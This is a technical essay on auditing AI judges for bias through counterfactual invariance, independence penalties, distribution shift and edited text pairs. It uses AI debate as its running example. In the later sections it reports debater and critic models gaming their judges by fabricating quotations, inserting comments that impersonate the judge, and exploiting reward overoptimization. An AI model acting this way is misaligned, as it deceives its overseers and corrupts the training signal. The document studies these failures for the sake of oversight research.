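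Fairness researchers call the unconditional test "demographic parity" and the test that conditions on the label "equalized odds." A third condition, calibration, requires accepted arguments to be correct equally often in both groups. The judge fails this condition too, as the last row of the table shows.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a version of calibration to audit and correct language-model judges. It defines bias as a gap between the judge's confidence in an answer and the rate at which humans prefer that answer, within a group of pairs such as those where one answer is longer. The paper distinguishes this from a counterfactual criterion. In the debate example, the judge would have to trust confident arguments more to become calibrated in both styles, because those arguments are right more often in these records. That makes sense if the aim is to predict human preferences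 on similar data, and the method did improve predictive performance on preference benchmarks. But it would be a poor way to prepare a judge for training debaters, who could learn to sound confident even when they are wrong.

Anthis and Veitch tested all three conditions on a dataset of people's incomes, to which they added a simulated attribute. They biased the data in three different ways and each time built a predictor meant to be counterfactually fair, by averaging its predictions over both values of the attribute. The gaps between the two groups were:

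| Source of the bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted labels | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection that depends on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection that depends on the inputs | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row the predictor nearly satisfies one condition and clearly violates the other two. Invariance alone does not guarantee calibration, however, because a constant judge is invariant but fails calibration whenever the label and the attribute are associated. The calibration result can therefore hold only if the judge also uses what the unaffected part of the text reveals about the label.

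In found data, the attribute is rarely unrelated to the truth, but an experimenter who constructs the data can make it so and avoid choosing between the first two tests. The detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues have this design, and an invariant judge would pass both the unconditional and the conditional test on them.

An audit of 1,000 debates like the ones in the example would often miss a small bias because the sample is too small. The correct side is confident in 700 of the debates and plain in 300, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 5 points between the two acceptance rates even if tone has no effect.

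### Training with the matching penalty

A developer can also train a judge to satisfy the appropriate independence, without any edited texts. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective:

prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, which is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' averages across a large family of smooth functions of the judge's score. Comparing only the average scores could miss a judge that gives confident arguments more extreme scores in both directions, because the highs and lows could cancel. With a suitable family of functions, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

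For an attribute with two values, such as plain (0) and confident (1), and a label with two values, the two forms are:

- Marginal penalty: MMD(scores when Z = 0, scores when Z = 1).
- Conditional penalty: MMD(scores when Z = 0 and Y = 0, scores when Z = 1 and Y = 0) + MMD(scores when Z = 0 and Y = 1, scores when Z = 1 and Y = 1).

The marginal penalty enforces f(X) ⟂ Z, and the conditional one enforces the same independence given Y. Both require a measurement of the attribute, or a proxy for it, for each training text. To train reward models, Wang and colleagues handle attributes that take many values, such as length, by sorting responses into bins and adding up the discrepancies between all pairs of bins.

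Veitch and colleagues tested the two penalties in 2021 on BERT, an early language model, tiny by current standards. In one experiment they took the opening words of Amazon clothing reviews and had the model predict whether the reviewer gave a high rating. For each review, they randomly chose one of two meaningless suffixes and attached it to the words "and" and "the". They then resampled the reviews so that the suffix predicted the rating. The reviewer's opinion determines what the review says, so the data are anti-causal, and the conditional penalty is the right one.

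Because the suffix was artificial, the researchers could swap it to get an essentially perfect counterfactual. The predicted label changed on as few as 1.4% of the swapped reviews with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty also stabilized the model's predictions but made its accuracy very low, as one would expect from the debate arithmetic.

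Veitch and colleagues then tried a natural attribute, the sentiment of a review, using its star rating as a proxy. The model predicted helpfulness votes in the causal-direction version and whether the product was tagged as clothing in the anti-causal version. In both versions, they controlled how strongly sentiment and label were associated. To test the trained models, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

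The matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both versions. On the anti-causal reviews, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty. This may be because a model can equalize its outputs across groups by using the attribute to offset the difference between them, as in the debate example with the overruled judge.

These results are good evidence that the wrong penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that the right one produces invariance in general. The suffix was easy to ignore because it was unrelated to anything else in the review, and swapping adjectives from a list changes only a small part of what makes a review positive. Veitch and colleagues also found that the matching penalty improved accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed, which is a benefit separate from invariance.

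### Judges that pass the test and still depend on tone

Theorem 3.2 implies that every invariant judge shows the matching independence, but a judge can show it without being invariant. Fawkes and Evans demonstrate how much the two properties can differ, using a model with only two variables, the attribute and a yes-or-no outcome.

Suppose that tone is assigned at random and a judge accepts 80% of confident arguments and 80% of plain ones. Its verdicts are independent of tone, so it passes. Very different judges could have produced the same records:

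| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both versions | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Rejects both versions | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Accepts only the confident version | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Accepts only the plain version | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of verdicts that depend on tone | 0% | 20% | 40% |

All three judges accept 80% of the arguments in each tone, so no number of ordinary records would let us distinguish them. Fawkes and Evans describe the possibilities with a single parameter λ, unrelated to the weight λ in training. Here λ is the share of arguments that the judge would reject in both tones, which is 0.2 for Judge 1, 0.1 for Judge 2 and 0 for Judge 3. It can take any value from 0 to 0.2, the share rejected in each tone, and the judge is invariant only when λ is 0.2.

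To prove their Proposition 4.4, Fawkes and Evans take a judge that accepts half of all arguments, so that anywhere from 0% to 100% of its verdicts could depend on tone. They place tone and verdict in a larger model and generate all the other variables independently of them. Every independence that an auditor might test for then holds, but the share of verdicts that depend on tone could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so no set of independences limits that share. Proposition 4.5 extends the result to non-constant functions of a text, such as a judge.

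Proposition 4.4 also shows that exactly invariant models have zero volume among the discrete models that satisfy the independences. In practice, it matters more that there is no limit on the flips.

Unlike independence, accuracy can put an upper limit on how often a judge's verdict changes with tone. If there are two possible verdicts and tone does not affect which one is correct, a verdict that changes with tone must be wrong in one of the two versions. A judge that is 95% accurate in both styles can therefore change its verdict in at most 10% of debates. For the judge that is 80% accurate, the limit is 40%. These limits assume that the judge would be as accurate on the versions nobody wrote as on those it was tested on, and they are of little use when no one knows the right answer.

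The same gap caused a dispute in fairness research. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argued that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to become counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) replied that the proof treats a mathematical construct as a real background cause, and gave a counterexample.

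Silva's example also applies to judges. Suppose a judge gives confident arguments higher scores, and a developer corrects this by subtracting the average score for each tone and dividing by that tone's standard deviation. If the raw scores are normally distributed within each tone, the corrected scores have the same distribution in both tones, so they are independent of tone. Whether they are invariant depends on the correlation between the scores the same argument gets when plain and when confident.

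If that correlation is 1, every argument keeps its corrected score when the tone changes. If it is 0.5, arguments that score one standard deviation above the average when plain will score, on average, only half a standard deviation above it when confident, with considerable variation. The records are identical in both cases. Silva observes that no experiment could reveal the difference for human attributes, whereas a pair of edited texts could.

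Anthis and Veitch prove that invariance and the matching independence are equivalent, but they assume faithfulness, which means that independence never arises from causal effects canceling out. This assumption may be reasonable for a judge that wasn't trained to pass the test. It is harder to defend after training with an MMD penalty, because such training rewards any solution that produces the independence, including one in which opposite effects cancel. Silva makes a similar point about predictors constructed to satisfy demographic parity. When the penalty matched the data, the BERT models still mostly became less sensitive to the edits, so cancellation is worth checking for but not inevitable.

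### When skill affects both tone and evidence

The graphs behind Theorem 3.2 also allow a shared cause of tone and the label, but not a shared cause of tone and the substance of the text. The latter is common in real debates, where a skilled debater may both write more confidently and choose better evidence. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this restriction as the main limitation of their paper.

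Skilled debaters might write 80% of the confident arguments that defend the truth and 40% of the plain ones. Among these arguments, a judge that ignores tone might accept 80% of those by skilled debaters and 50% of the rest. It would accept 74% of the confident arguments and 62% of the plain ones, so it would fail the conditional test even though it is invariant to tone. A conditional penalty would push this judge to close the 12-point gap, either by marking down confident arguments or by giving less weight to good evidence.

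The test can also pass a biased judge. If the skilled debaters are the plain writers, so that the two percentages swap, a judge that ignores tone accepts 62% of the confident arguments and 74% of the plain ones. A judge that is 12 points more likely to accept any argument when it is confident would accept 74% of both and pass.

Skill is only one such cause. A debater's beliefs may be another, since a debater that believes its side may both sound surer and find better arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that such debaters are more persuasive. Carro and colleagues used copies of one model as both debaters, which removes differences in general ability but not in belief. In mathematics, the difficulty of the question can also be a cause, since a hard problem may make a model both hedge more and make more mistakes.

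Preference data have the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that prompts about professional matters tend to produce formal responses, so topic and tone are correlated. They also describe medical experts who ask about niche subjects, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers more than other users would. Expertise then affects the question, the answer's style and the rating.

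If the shared cause is recorded, the auditor can compare cases in which it has the same value. Fawkes and Evans show that an invariant judge's verdicts must be independent of the attribute given any valid adjustment set. Such a set accounts for every non-causal connection between the attribute and the verdict and includes no variable on the causal route between them. All three parts of Theorem 3.2 follow from this more general result. In the example with skilled debaters, the adjustment set contains the truth and the debater's skill. The judge accepts 80% of correct arguments by skilled debaters in either tone, and 50% of correct arguments by the others in either tone.

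This requires an accurate measure of skill, and a rough one will leave part of the gap unexplained. An auditor without one can assign the tone at random before the debaters write, as long as the instruction does not also change the evidence they choose. Otherwise, an editor has to write the missing version of each argument.

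## What an invariant judge guarantees on new data

An independence test shows how a judge treats existing records. A developer also wants to know how well the judge will do on later debates, where confident debaters may be right more or less often than before. Veitch and colleagues prove that counterfactual invariance protects a judge against some changes of this kind.

### Which changes the theory covers

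They call the training distribution P and a new distribution Q causally compatible if both follow the same causal graph, each label is equally frequent in both, and only the confounder or the selection rule differs. In symbols,

P = ∫ P(X, Y, Z | U, S = 1) dP̃(U) and Q = ∫ P(X, Y, Z | U, S̃ = 1) dQ̃(U),

where U is the confounder, P̃ and Q̃ are its distributions in the two datasets, and S and S̃ are the two selection rules. If book reviews are rare in training and common later on, the confounder has changed. If the training data include only films with many reviews and the finished classifier has to rate every film, the selection has changed.

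Suppose two archives of debates with assigned sides are drawn from the same pool. One is selected to favor debates in which the confident side was right, so that side is right in 70% of them. The other is selected to favor debates in which the confident side was wrong, so the confident side is right in only 30%. The archives are compatible if each assigned side is correct equally often in both. An archive of debates about contract law would not be compatible with one about geography, because good evidence looks different in law.

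The labels must be equally frequent because the best verdict depends on how common correct arguments are, even when tone plays no part. Suppose 80% of correct arguments and 20% of wrong ones cite a precise figure. If half of all arguments are correct, an argument with a figure is correct 80% of the time, and the judge should accept it. If only a tenth are correct, that probability drops to 31%, and the judge should reject the same argument. If 40% are correct, the probability is 73%, and the judge should still accept it.

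Small changes in label frequency therefore do little harm, and *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) concludes the same about anti-causal data. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) adds that invariance should still help after a larger change, because it removes the part of the text whose relation to the label varies.

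### The best invariant judge stays the best

Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues concerns the judge with the lowest expected loss in training among all judges that are invariant to Z. The loss is either squared error or cross-entropy, two standard measures of how far predictions are from the labels. If the new data are causally compatible with the training data, this judge also has the lowest loss among invariant judges on the new data, provided that any one of these conditions holds:

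1. The data are anti-causal.
2. The data are causal-direction, with no confounding (though there may be selection), and the association between attribute and label is purely spurious.
3. The data are causal-direction, with no selection (though there may be confounding), the association is purely spurious, and the substance and the confounder have additive effects on the label: Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + g̃(U) + ξ, where the noise ξ averages zero whatever the substance.

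Under either loss, the best invariant judge outputs the average label for texts with the same substance, E[Y | X_Z^⊥], so to prove the result it is enough to show that this average is the same in both datasets. In anti-causal data, Bayes' rule gives the average from the frequency of each label and how often each label gives rise to that substance. Compatibility ensures that the label frequencies are the same in both datasets. Once the label is known, how often the substance occurs doesn't depend on the confounder or the selection rule.

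An example shows why confounding requires additivity. Suppose careful raters approve 80% of strong arguments and 20% of weak ones, while partisan raters approve 40% of strong arguments and 60% of weak ones. If half the arguments are strong, both groups approve half of what they read, so the mix of raters doesn't affect the label frequencies. When 90% of the raters are careful, strong arguments win approval 76% of the time and weak ones 24%. When only 10% are careful, the figures are 44% and 56%, so the best invariant judge from the first dataset now favors the arguments that raters approve less often. Additivity rules this out by requiring the confounder to raise or lower approval by the same amount for strong and weak arguments.

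When labels have two values, the proof also implies that the joint distribution of substance and label is the same in both datasets, so every invariant judge keeps its accuracy, not only the best one.

### A judge that uses tone

Suppose, as before, that the confident side is right in 70% of the training debates and that an invariant judge picks the correct side 80% of the time on average. The evidence is clear in half the debates, where this judge is right 95% of the time, and unclear in the other half, where it is right 65% of the time. A second judge follows the evidence when it is clear and sides with the confident debater when it isn't.

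In training, the second judge is right in 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5% of debates, slightly more than the invariant judge. It does much worse if the association reverses:

| Debates in which the confident side is right | Invariant judge | Judge that uses tone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 92.5% |
| 70% (training) | 80% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 52.5% |

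Using tone improves accuracy whenever the confident side is right more than 65% of the time. Ordinary training would therefore select the second judge, which gains 2.5 points on data like the training set but loses 17.5 if the confident side is right 30% of the time instead of 70%.

### When invariance is also the safest choice

A developer who knows only that the new data will be compatible with the old might want the judge that does best in the worst case. By Theorem 4.4, the best invariant judge is also that judge if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and the data have overlap. Overlap means that each value of the attribute occurs with more than one label, so confident and plain arguments are each sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

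If a judge gains from using tone on certain combinations of tone and label, the proof keeps the tone, swaps the label, and selects a dataset of the swapped combinations, on which this judge does worse than the invariant one. The proof needs overlap because the swapped combinations have to exist. They don't exist in the archive that dropped every debate side B wrote plainly and lost, because side B won every plain debate that remains.

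If the association is not purely spurious, the best invariant judge can be worse than another judge on every compatible dataset. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the whole text is a single mark that appears only when the label and the attribute are both 1. In a debate, the mark might be a working link to a primary source, which debaters include only when they are both right and writing confidently.

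Suppose half the arguments are correct and half are confident, independently of each other. The link then appears in a quarter of them, all correct. A judge that accepts only arguments with the link is right 75% of the time. An invariant judge has to ignore the link, because rewriting the argument in a plain tone would remove it. With no other evidence, the invariant judge is right 50% of the time. This loss of accuracy doesn't make it any safer, because the link is a reliable sign of a correct argument in every compatible dataset. Defining tone as the adverbs alone would avoid the loss, because a plain rewrite would then keep the link.

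Even when an invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance, it is rarely the best predictor for a particular dataset. Jiang and Veitch therefore split the predictor into an invariant part and a correction, f(X) = g(X) + M·h(X), where h captures what varies between datasets and a developer can learn the weights M from a few labelled examples. The correction seems sensible for a judge that grades finished work from a known source. In a judge used to train debaters, though, it could lead the judge to reward a confident tone again.

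### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory in 2021 with BERT classifiers and the two independence penalties described earlier. In their training set of Amazon reviews, the sentiment of a review matched its label only 30% of the time, so a classifier could improve its accuracy by predicting the label that didn't match the sentiment. The test sets had different match rates, but all had equal numbers of each label to keep them compatible with the training data.

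Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the rate of matching rose. In the causal-direction version, it was below chance at a matching rate of 80%. The penalty that fitted the causal structure gave the best accuracy on the shifted test sets but somewhat reduced accuracy on reviews like those in training.

They also used the MNLI sentence pairs, in which negation words are much more common in contradictions. These data are anti-causal because annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. The researchers grouped the pairs by label and by the presence of negation, then examined each classifier's worst group. The conditional penalty greatly raised accuracy on that group and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty brought no improvement.

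These results agree with the theory, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers built the shifts in the reviews to satisfy its assumptions. For the causal-direction reviews, they created the association by using different helpful-vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, which imitates a confounder rather than introducing one. The classifiers were only approximately invariant, so the experiments test the penalties as well as the theorem.

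### Invariance across environments

An older method needs no measurement of the attribute but does need several training datasets. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, no single weight on the grass suits both, so the method should discard the grass and keep the shape of the animal. The practical version minimizes

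Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ), with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where Φ is the predictor and Rᵉ its average loss in environment e. The penalty is positive if stretching or shrinking all the scores slightly would reduce the loss in some environment. With a single environment, the method has no way to tell a stable correlation from an unstable one. Counterfactual invariance, by contrast, compares versions of one text, and the penalties for it need only one dataset in which someone has measured the attribute.

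The two approaches also protect against different changes. Arjovsky and colleagues allow almost any change in how the inputs arise, as long as the label still depends on its causes in the same way. A predictor that is safe under all those changes can use only the causes of the label. Jiang and Veitch point out that the text contains none of these causes if the label causes the whole text. Causal compatibility allows fewer changes, so a judge can use more of the text.

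In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that in a linear model, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features, and otherwise relies on those features. In the non-linear case, they construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the penalized loss and looks almost perfectly invariant in training, but has almost zero accuracy once the unstable correlations reverse.

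Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report better results on text. They added artificial shortcuts to three classification datasets, arising from the label, a confounder or selection, and used two training environments where the shortcut differed in strength. The method lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points on data like the training set and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed. The gains extended to an anti-causal dataset whose label frequencies the researchers had kept constant. But they trained only a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the objection about non-linear predictors still stands.

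The same study tried real actors' names, linking Morgan Freeman to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. Adding a misleading name lowered the accuracy of an ordinary classifier by 18.6 points on average, and that of one trained with a strong penalty by 4.9 points. But the strong penalty reduced accuracy across all test conditions from 73.9% to 70.4%, while a weaker one slightly increased it.

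### Accuracy and attributes nobody named

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant judges only with one another, so the best of them may still be inaccurate. If the substance of the arguments reveals little about the truth, the best invariant judge will perform poorly in training and equally poorly on new data. It would also learn to agree with the expert readers who supplied the labels if they all wrongly believed, for example, that Everest's summit was farthest from the centre of the Earth.

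By definition, invariance to tone also doesn't guarantee invariance to length, bold type or any other attribute that the analyst left out of Z. Kenton and colleagues found that such attributes appear once training begins. With critiques capped at 150 words, their critic became more aggressive and used bold text and emphatic language. Against a weaker judge, it routinely made up quotations from the solution it was criticizing.

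The model that wrote solutions without an opponent used a stranger trick, inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Few analysts would have listed impersonating the judge as a presentation attribute in advance.

### A debater that trains against the judge

Veitch and colleagues wrote about classifiers, not writers who learn from a classifier's output, so applying their theorem to debate training requires some inference. Causal compatibility allows the association between tone and truth to change, but requires the way a given side and tone produce a text to stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes how the debater writes, so the theorem's premise no longer holds.

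Suppose a judge ignores tone, accepts every argument that contains a precise figure, and rejects the rest. If half of all arguments are correct, and 80% of correct arguments and 20% of wrong ones contain such a figure, the judge is right 80% of the time. If debaters defending wrong answers then learn to include figures in 80% of their arguments, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, even though it is still invariant to tone and half of all arguments are still correct.

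Researchers have studied this kind of reaction outside debate for years. *Performative Prediction* (2020) describes predictions that change what they predict, as when traffic forecasts alter traffic. In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better decision. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming, which changes only the decision, from improvement, which changes the quality the decision is supposed to track. They prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem.

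For judges, whether a gain is gaming or real improvement depends on the causal direction. Rewriting side B's argument doesn't change how far Everest's summit is from the centre of the Earth, so when the sides are fixed, any gain a debater on the wrong side makes from training is gaming. A model that chooses its own answer to a mathematics problem can improve, because different working may lead it to the correct answer. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) relies on the fact that when people change features that cause a good outcome, the outcome really improves. But counterfactual invariance only prevents the judge from using features that the attribute affects, and the remaining features, such as precise figures, may not cause correctness.

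The definition requires invariance only "almost everywhere", which leaves another gap. A trained debater may write in the judge's name even if no debater on record ever did. The judge could then respond to such texts in any way, even letting tone decide the verdict, without violating the definition.

Developers often limit how far training can move a model by penalizing its divergence from the starting model. With the usual penalty, the ideal trained model produces text x with probability proportional to

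p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/τ),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the judge's score and τ is the weight of the penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this an exponential tilting of the starting model. Texts with zero probability stay at zero, so one can infer that a judge which was exactly invariant on everything the starting model could write would remain invariant on what the trained model writes.

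Real judges are only approximately invariant, and tilting can make rare exceptions common. Suppose one text in a million contains a confident phrase that leads the judge to overrate it by 2 points, and all texts would otherwise score the same. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the relative weight of those texts by e²⁰, about 485 million, and they become 99.8% of the output. If the judge overrates them by only 1 point, they reach about 2%. An audit of 10,000 ordinary debates would probably contain none of these texts.

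Sampling many answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest has a similar effect. If a flaw affects one answer in a thousand, a thousand samples have a 63% chance of including at least one flawed answer, which will be kept if it scores highest.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, warns that an optimized model may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, where good past accuracy guarantees nothing. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which optimizing a reward that looked predictive in training lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

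*Better Call Reward* (2026) reported such a shift in a model trained on legal reasoning. The model's answers contained almost no citations or legal jargon before training but noticeable amounts afterwards, and they grew by 87 words on average. In the second half of training, the reward the model was optimizing averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03.

Invariance is still useful in a judge that trains debaters, because a debater can't raise its score by changing the tone alone, as long as the invariance holds on the texts the debater writes. Closing off one exploit can also matter a great deal in practice, as the cap on length did for Kenton and colleagues. But a developer can't rely on an audit done before training. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining a model on the shifted data soon leads to the same problem, because deploying the new model shifts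 the data again. The developer therefore needs to test the judge repeatedly on edited versions of the debater's latest arguments.

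## Making edited pairs and checking them

An audit with edited texts needs pairs that differ in only one known respect. Any other change the edit makes is off-target, and a judge that reacts to it may look biased when it isn't. If the edit doesn't change the intended attribute, a biased judge may look invariant.

### What each kind of edit tests

Two edits from the mountain debate show the difference:

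| | Label-preserving edit | Label-flipping edit |
|---|---|---|
| Place | side B's last sentence | the question |
| Before | "probably the answer" | "farthest from the centre of the Earth" |
| After | "beyond question the answer" | "highest above sea level" |
| Correct verdict | Chimborazo both times | Chimborazo, then Everest |
| Sign of a fault | the verdict changes | the verdict stays the same |

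The label-flipping edit changes the question because rewriting the arguments would leave the correct answer unchanged. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of edit on a dataset of claims and arguments. One argument is that school uniforms emphasize the social divisions they are supposed to remove. It counts against the claim that pupils should wear uniforms, but changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim makes it count in favour. The argument stays the same, so its style cannot explain the new label.

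Test suites for AI judges now include both edits that should change the judge's verdict and edits that should not. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), one set of edits makes a response clearly violate the grading rubric while keeping its topic and structure. Other edits paraphrase or reformat the response without changing its meaning.

### Human editors

In the best-known example of editing by hand, Kaushik and colleagues gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to edit the review so that the opposite sentiment label fit, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Over four weeks, the researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2% because the revision was spam or hadn't changed the sentiment. They then picked one approved revision of each review at random, except for 60 reviews that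 had none.

They also had workers edit sentence pairs that use the same three labels as MNLI, changing one sentence and leaving the other alone. Three different workers then checked whether the new label fitted each pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements themselves. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review. The researchers paid 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check, for a total of $10,778.

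Some workers swapped adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others put quotation marks around "thriller-drama" to suggest sarcasm, or turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic". Two workers with the same review seldom changed the same places. On average, the places both changed made up 25.5% of the places either changed, and only 16.2% for the longest reviews. There are evidently many ways to flip a label without gratuitous changes, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the edited words are the only ones that matter.

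Gardner and colleagues preferred experts to crowd workers for writing contrast sets, which are groups of close variants of one test case, typically with a different correct label from the original. Researchers who knew a dataset well, in most cases its authors, wrote the variants by hand for ten datasets. Each variant usually took one to three minutes, so 1,000 took roughly 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would be tailored to that model's weaknesses.

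A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every version right, including the original. On the dataset with the school uniforms, RoBERTa was right on 90.3% of the original cases and 85.7% of the variants, but its consistency was 78.8%. People did about equally well on originals and variants, so the variants weren't simply harder. High consistency is weaker evidence than low consistency, because no set can include every text close to the original.

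A third approach is to change one aspect of a text and measure how much the correct verdict should move. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) did this with restaurant reviews. Crowd workers changed what a review implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise and tried to keep the rest the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." This turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled all four aspects of each text, so researchers can also detect a food edit that accidentally changed the service.

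Other workers' star ratings showed how much a score should change after an edit. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average. An auditor could use such figures to check whether a judge that gives graded scores reacts too strongly to a relevant change.

About 99% of the edits achieved their aim, but many were not small. The distribution of edit distances, scaled by text length, had peaks at 0.28 and 0.77, where 0 means no change. Abraham and colleagues kept all versions of a review together when they divided the data for training and testing, so that no model would be tested on a near-copy of a review it was trained on.

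### Rules and language models as editors

A program can make exactly the same change every time. The edits in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) alter spelling and punctuation but never add, remove or reorder content words, and anyone can reproduce them from the same random seed. But the researchers assumed the labels still applied and did not check every text.

Rule-based edits work best when they leave the judged text unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) covers seven biases of AI judges. Four of its edits only add a note before or after an answer, and a fifth inserts citation markers between the existing words. The other two, for length and sentiment, required a language model to change the prose, so the researchers had people compare the quality of 500 pairs of those two kinds.

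Rules are too narrow for most attributes. A program that replaces "probably" with "certainly" will miss "I'd guess" and "it seems", and it will turn "more probably than not" into nonsense. A language model can handle all of these, but it may also change something other than the intended attribute.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses both methods. Its edits to mathematics problems are exact because they only replace or remove one sentence of opinion. In its texts about lawyers and paralegals, Claude Opus changes every sign of a person's gender, even names in email addresses. It must leave everything else alone, including awkward phrasing, but may declare an edit infeasible. Claude Sonnet then checks each rewrite, and the researchers discard those that fail. Letting the editor decline seems wise, since a forced edit is likely to be bad.

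Telling a model to preserve meaning doesn't ensure that it will. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) told the language model Gemma 4 31B to reword short passages around one fixed sentence and keep every fact and qualification. A review of 24 of these rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20. One rewrite stated a tentative inference about halos and filaments without qualification.

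Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to lengthen scientific claims without changing their meaning. Their editing model added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that isn't in the evidence. In 67.4% of the first 46 sentence pairs, most annotators thought that one version claimed more than the evidence supported. Chen and colleagues revised the prompt three times without solving the problem. They then had a program reject any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list, and the rate fell to 10.9%. Filtering a model's edits with a rule may therefore work better than lengthening the prompt. Rewriting a text twice can also offset some side effects of editing.

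### Who checks the edits

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), two experts checked a sample of edited pairs for whether the edit had introduced the intended attribute and whether the better response was still the better one. The second check suits a judge that picks a winner, but it is too lenient for a judge that gives scores, because an edit can lower the quality of the better response and still leave it better than the other.

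Chen and colleagues used a stricter procedure with three separate families of models:

1. A model from the first family wrote the edit.
2. A model from the second checked that the facts were the same, that only the intended element had changed, that neither version referred to its source, and that the register was comparable. For harmless edits, it also checked that the claim covered the same cases.
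3. Three people decided whether one version claimed more than the evidence supported. They didn't know which version was the original or what any model had said about it.
4. Models from the third family acted as the judges under test.

The automatic stages removed 24.2% of the edits, mostly for changing the length too much, but the annotators still found many failures. According to most annotators, only 26 of the 45 edits meant to turn a single observation into a general rule did so. If the other 19 had stayed in the test, a judge that correctly kept its verdict would have looked insensitive. Chen and colleagues also dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time, a limit they had set in advance.

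Using people for every check is expensive, so many researchers let a language model decide whether an edit flipped the label. The result depends heavily on which model they use. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such checkers with 90 human participants. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had edited news stories to change their topic. People thought 80% of the edits they saw had worked, while the checkers' figures ranged from 31% to 62%. On film reviews, most checkers counted more successes than people did, so no fixed correction would work.

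The checkers whose verdicts were closest to people's came from a different model family than the editor and had no extra training on the dataset. Classifiers that did have this training were usually the most accurate at the original task but often among the worst at checking edits. Even the best checkers differed from people by 22.78% on average. These were mostly small or older models, and stronger ones may do better. The participants also agreed with one another only moderately, so their verdicts were an imperfect standard.

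Requiring two checkers to approve each edit makes the accepted pairs more reliable but discards many good ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) applied this rule to 529 edits from CEBaB, with two language models as the checkers. Human labels marked 89 of the edits as failed. The rule rejected 84% of those, which raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%. It also rejected half of the edits that people had found correct, partly for clumsy wording or changes of meaning that the human labels didn't cover.

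If edits are easy to produce, discarding good pairs is usually better than keeping bad ones. But filtering also changes the sample, so if the filter mostly rejects long or difficult texts, the audit will show how the judge treats short and easy ones.

### Testing the checker

You can test a checker by planting errors and counting how many it misses. In Kaliutau's main experiment, each of 80 passages contained one change of meaning, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" where the source had "roughly 1.5 percent". Four language models judged whether each edited passage preserved the meaning of the original, once with only that change and once with the surrounding prose also reworded.

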